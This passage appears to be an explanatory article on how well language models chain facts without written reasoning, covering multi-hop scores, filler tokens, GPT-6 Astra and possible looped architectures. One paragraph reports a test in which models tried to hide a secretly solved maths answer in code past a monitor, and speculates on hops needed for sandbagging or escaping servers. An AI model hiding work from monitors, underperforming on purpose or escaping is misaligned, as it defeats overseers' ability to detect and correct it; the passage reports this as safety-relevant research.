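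Like elements, award winners and US states are convenient because a number can identify them, either the year of the award or the state's place in the order of joining the union. A further hop can then lead to another fact about that winner or state. There are so many possible answers that guessing is right less than 5% of the time.

Greenblatt's scores for direct answers were:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
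|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. On three-hop questions, GPT-4 scored 3.9%, which is also no better than guessing could achieve, and Claude Opus 4 scored 7%, which is only a little better.

Suppose a model knows all the facts and each handoff from one fact to the next succeeds with the same probability. A two-hop question has one handoff and a three-hop question has two, so Gemini 3 Pro's 60% on two-hop questions predicts 36% on three-hop questions, very close to the 34% it scored. The prediction for four-hop questions is 22%, but Gemini did much worse, which suggests that a constant error rate doesn't fully explain its failures there. One obvious possibility is that it runs out of layers. The four-hop questions could also be harder for other reasons, and the calculation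 ignores any facts that Gemini didn't know.

The scores are best treated as rough, partly because the questions use only a few kinds of fact. A model that is good with numbered lists could do better here than on questions about spouses and birthplaces. On the other hand, integers are more like the years in Yang and colleagues' dataset, on which older models almost always failed, than like the countries. The scores also depend on how familiar the facts are. Mozart's age at death is much better known than that of a minor composer, so a dataset with more obscure people would give lower scores for the same ability to chain facts.

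The result for Gemini 3 Pro is also harder to interpret because users can't switch off the model's reasoning, so Greenblatt needed a workaround to make it answer immediately. The workaround might have made the model perform worse than it could, and it may not have prevented all hidden reasoning.

### Why meaningless extra tokens help

Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% on two hops and 34% on three with the help of filler tokens, extra text after the question that contains nothing useful. Without them, it scored 46% and 18%. The relative gain is much larger for three hops, but the handoff calculation can account for both gains. If filler raises the success rate of each handoff from 46% to 60%, three-hop accuracy should rise from 21% to 36%.

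It isn't obvious why this works. Filler tokens add positions but no layers, so unlike a chain of thought, they don't increase the maximum number of dependent steps the model can perform.

The extra positions do give the model room for more parallel computation. While it is still working out Mozart's age, it might look up elements 33 to 37 at different positions, then pick the right one once it has the age. Or it might do the same lookup several times, so that errors partly cancel out. Both ideas are guesses, but either would mean that the model spreads its work over positions as well as layers, and that at least some of its failures without filler weren't due to a lack of depth.

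For comparison, Greenblatt also used sums of independently recalled facts. Adding two people's ages at death requires two lookups, but neither depends on the other, so the model can do both at once. Small transformers showed a similar contrast between comparing facts and chaining them. Extra positions should clearly help with a sum. In a chain, they can help only by making each lookup more reliable or by letting the model start several possible second lookups early.

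Other models and tasks also benefit from filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested arithmetic and four-digit multiplication, with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Gemini 3 and Claude Opus models gained the most, while Zhipu's GLM-5 showed no significant improvement on either task. GPT-5.5 rose from 98.5% to 100% on multiplication. The results support the general idea that models can use extra positions, but because these tasks require computation rather than recall, they don't show how filler helps models chain facts.

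### Longer chains in GPT-6 Astra

The first figures for Astra come from Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, which compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts. Each model answered every prompt at least 20 times, for 540 answers per model. The prompts told the models to begin with the final answer, and OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens every time. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

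Four of the prompts are longer and longer versions of one question. In the shortest, the model has to find the inventor whose name Belgrade's airport bears, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The next version doesn't mention Belgrade and describes it as the last national capital down the Danube. Another replaces the Danube with the longest river through Ulm, and the longest replaces Ulm with Einstein's birthplace. If counting the letters is one step, the results were:

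| Question starts from | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein | 6 | 20% | 0% |

The last drop is the most informative. Astra almost certainly knows where Einstein was born, yet starting from him instead of from Ulm cut its accuracy from 62% to 20%. With 50 attempts on one version and 20 on the other, that drop is too large to put down to luck, though the one from 70% to 62% could easily be.

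These questions are easier to guess than Greenblatt's. Most surnames have between four and nine letters, so a model that understood only the last part of the question could guess among about six elements and be right fairly often. Astra's 20% on the longest version is roughly what such guessing would achieve, but its 62% and 70% are far above that.

Astra also scored 100% on two versions of a question about a physicist whose first name begins like the name of a grain. One version described the grain as the one used to brew sake. The other described Japan by its flag and the grain as the one used to brew the country's national drink. Sol scored 0% and 5%. The second version may not add as many steps as it seems to, because a grain used to brew a national drink suggests rice, whatever the country.

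Subramani informally estimates that Astra can handle chains of about four or five hops when at least one fact is fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. Subramani reports no error bars, warns that the hop counts in the charts may be off by one, and mostly shows prompts on which Sol did badly. Twenty attempts at one question also measure only how reliably a model answers that question. Nobody seems to have published a score for Astra on a large set of chained natural facts, so its 62% and 70% can't be compared directly with Gemini 3 Pro's 60%.

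*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* includes 1,000 questions from a task called N-hop lookup, with chains of up to ten hops. Astra answered all of them correctly, whereas GPT-5.5 had scored 63%. N-hop lookup probably puts its facts in the prompt, which makes long chains much easier. That would explain why Astra can handle ten hops here but has trouble at six steps when it has to recall stored facts.

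### Time horizons for answers without written steps

Researchers have also used the time people need to solve a problem to measure how hard a problem a model can solve directly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Astra had about a 50% chance of directly solving competition mathematics problems that take people 30.9 minutes. For Sol, the figure was 3.6 minutes. AISI notes that Astra's result may be inflated because the problems could have been in its training data.

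*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* used a broader set of 37 benchmarks and gave a best guess of 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the benchmarks, so the usual method no longer gave a sensible estimate. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and the result depends heavily on their assumption that Astra would score zero on these. The addition lowered the estimate for short-answer tasks from 150 minutes to 19. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had mastered gave about 9 minutes instead. One reader objected in the comments that Astra might well solve some of the longer tasks.

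We can't learn much about chaining facts from either figure. Subramani points out that people who know the relevant facts would need less than two minutes to answer the multi-hop questions that Astra fails. Astra's abilities are also very uneven. On the same set of benchmarks, it directly solved 77% of one set of competition mathematics problems, but only 31% of sudokus and 24% of crossword clues. Adding 500 filler tokens raised its score on the mathematics problems by 12 percentage points, but its score on N-hop lookup was already at the maximum.

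How much a model can do without written reasoning also matters for monitoring. In one of OpenAI's tests, models had to secretly solve a mathematics problem while working on a coding task and hide the answer in the code. Astra normally needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve these problems. Neither Astra nor Sol managed this without the monitor noticing. OpenAI concludes that Astra's ability to evade monitors may largely be limited to tasks that don't require a chain of thought. If newer models can do more without one, they may be able to evade monitors on more tasks. Subramani guesses that deliberately doing badly on a test in a simple way takes three hops or fewer, and that escaping from a company's servers takes many more.

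### What higher scores reveal about the mechanism

If a model reliably answers questions that nobody has asked before and that have too many possible answers to guess, it must be combining facts in some way. Higher scores on such questions are therefore good evidence that language models can do this in a single pass. Balesni and colleagues found earlier results on natural facts hard to interpret and turned to invented facts. The newer scores leave much less doubt about natural facts.

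The scores don't show how the model combines the facts. It could look them up one after another, or it could have direct links that skip the bridge entity, as some of the small models trained with identity examples do. Replacing Texas with California in Claude 3.5 Haiku showed that an answer depended on the bridge entity, but the experiment required access to the model's activations, which outsiders don't have for Gemini 3 Pro or Astra.

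Architecture is one possible reason for Astra's improvement. Before its release, news reports claimed that it uses recurrent depth, which would make it a looped transformer. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, who called using this technique "potentially reckless" because it could replace reasoning that people can read. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" but neither gave details nor denied it, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

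Subramani suspects that loops explain much of the gain, even if they make the computation at most twice as deep, because they give the model another chance to retrieve facts from early layers. The argument about layer order shows why a factor of two could matter so much. Suppose each fact sits in one random layer. A single pass can chain $k$ facts only if they happen to be in the right order, which has a probability of $1/k!$. With two passes, the chain can go back to the bottom once, and the probability becomes

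$$\frac{2^k-k}{k!}.$$

| Hops | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 17% | 83% |
| 4 | 4% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 22.5% |

A network with twice as many different layers would have the same chances as in the first column if it still stored each fact only once. It could match the second column by storing all the facts again in its upper half. The calculation assumes that every handoff works, but not every handoff worked in Fu and colleagues' looped models, so it illustrates Subramani's point and is not a prediction for Astra.

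The gain could have other causes. OpenAI attributes it to greater intelligence rather than to recurrence. Subramani considers this no explanation, because some specific mechanism must allow the extra steps. A larger model could hold more copies of each fact and so find more of them in the right order. Training data could also matter. Small transformers learned to compose facts much sooner when they saw more composed examples, so a company that trained its model on many generated multi-hop questions might see the same improvement without changing the architecture.

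Outsiders can't separate these possibilities for Astra. OpenAI describes the training data only as diverse datasets that it filters, and companies generally don't publish the size of their leading models. Two models from the same company may differ in size, data and architecture, so comparing Astra with Sol can't isolate the effect of any one. Isolating the effect of the number of passes would require models that differ in that number but share their training data and parameter count. So far, such models exist only at a much smaller scale.

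Editing a stored fact would be another useful test. If researchers change a model's record of Mozart's age at death from 35 to 36 and the model then answers "krypton" instead of "bromine", the answer must depend on that fact. If the model still answers "bromine", it may have stored the combination separately, or it may hold a second copy of Mozart's age at death that the edit didn't change.
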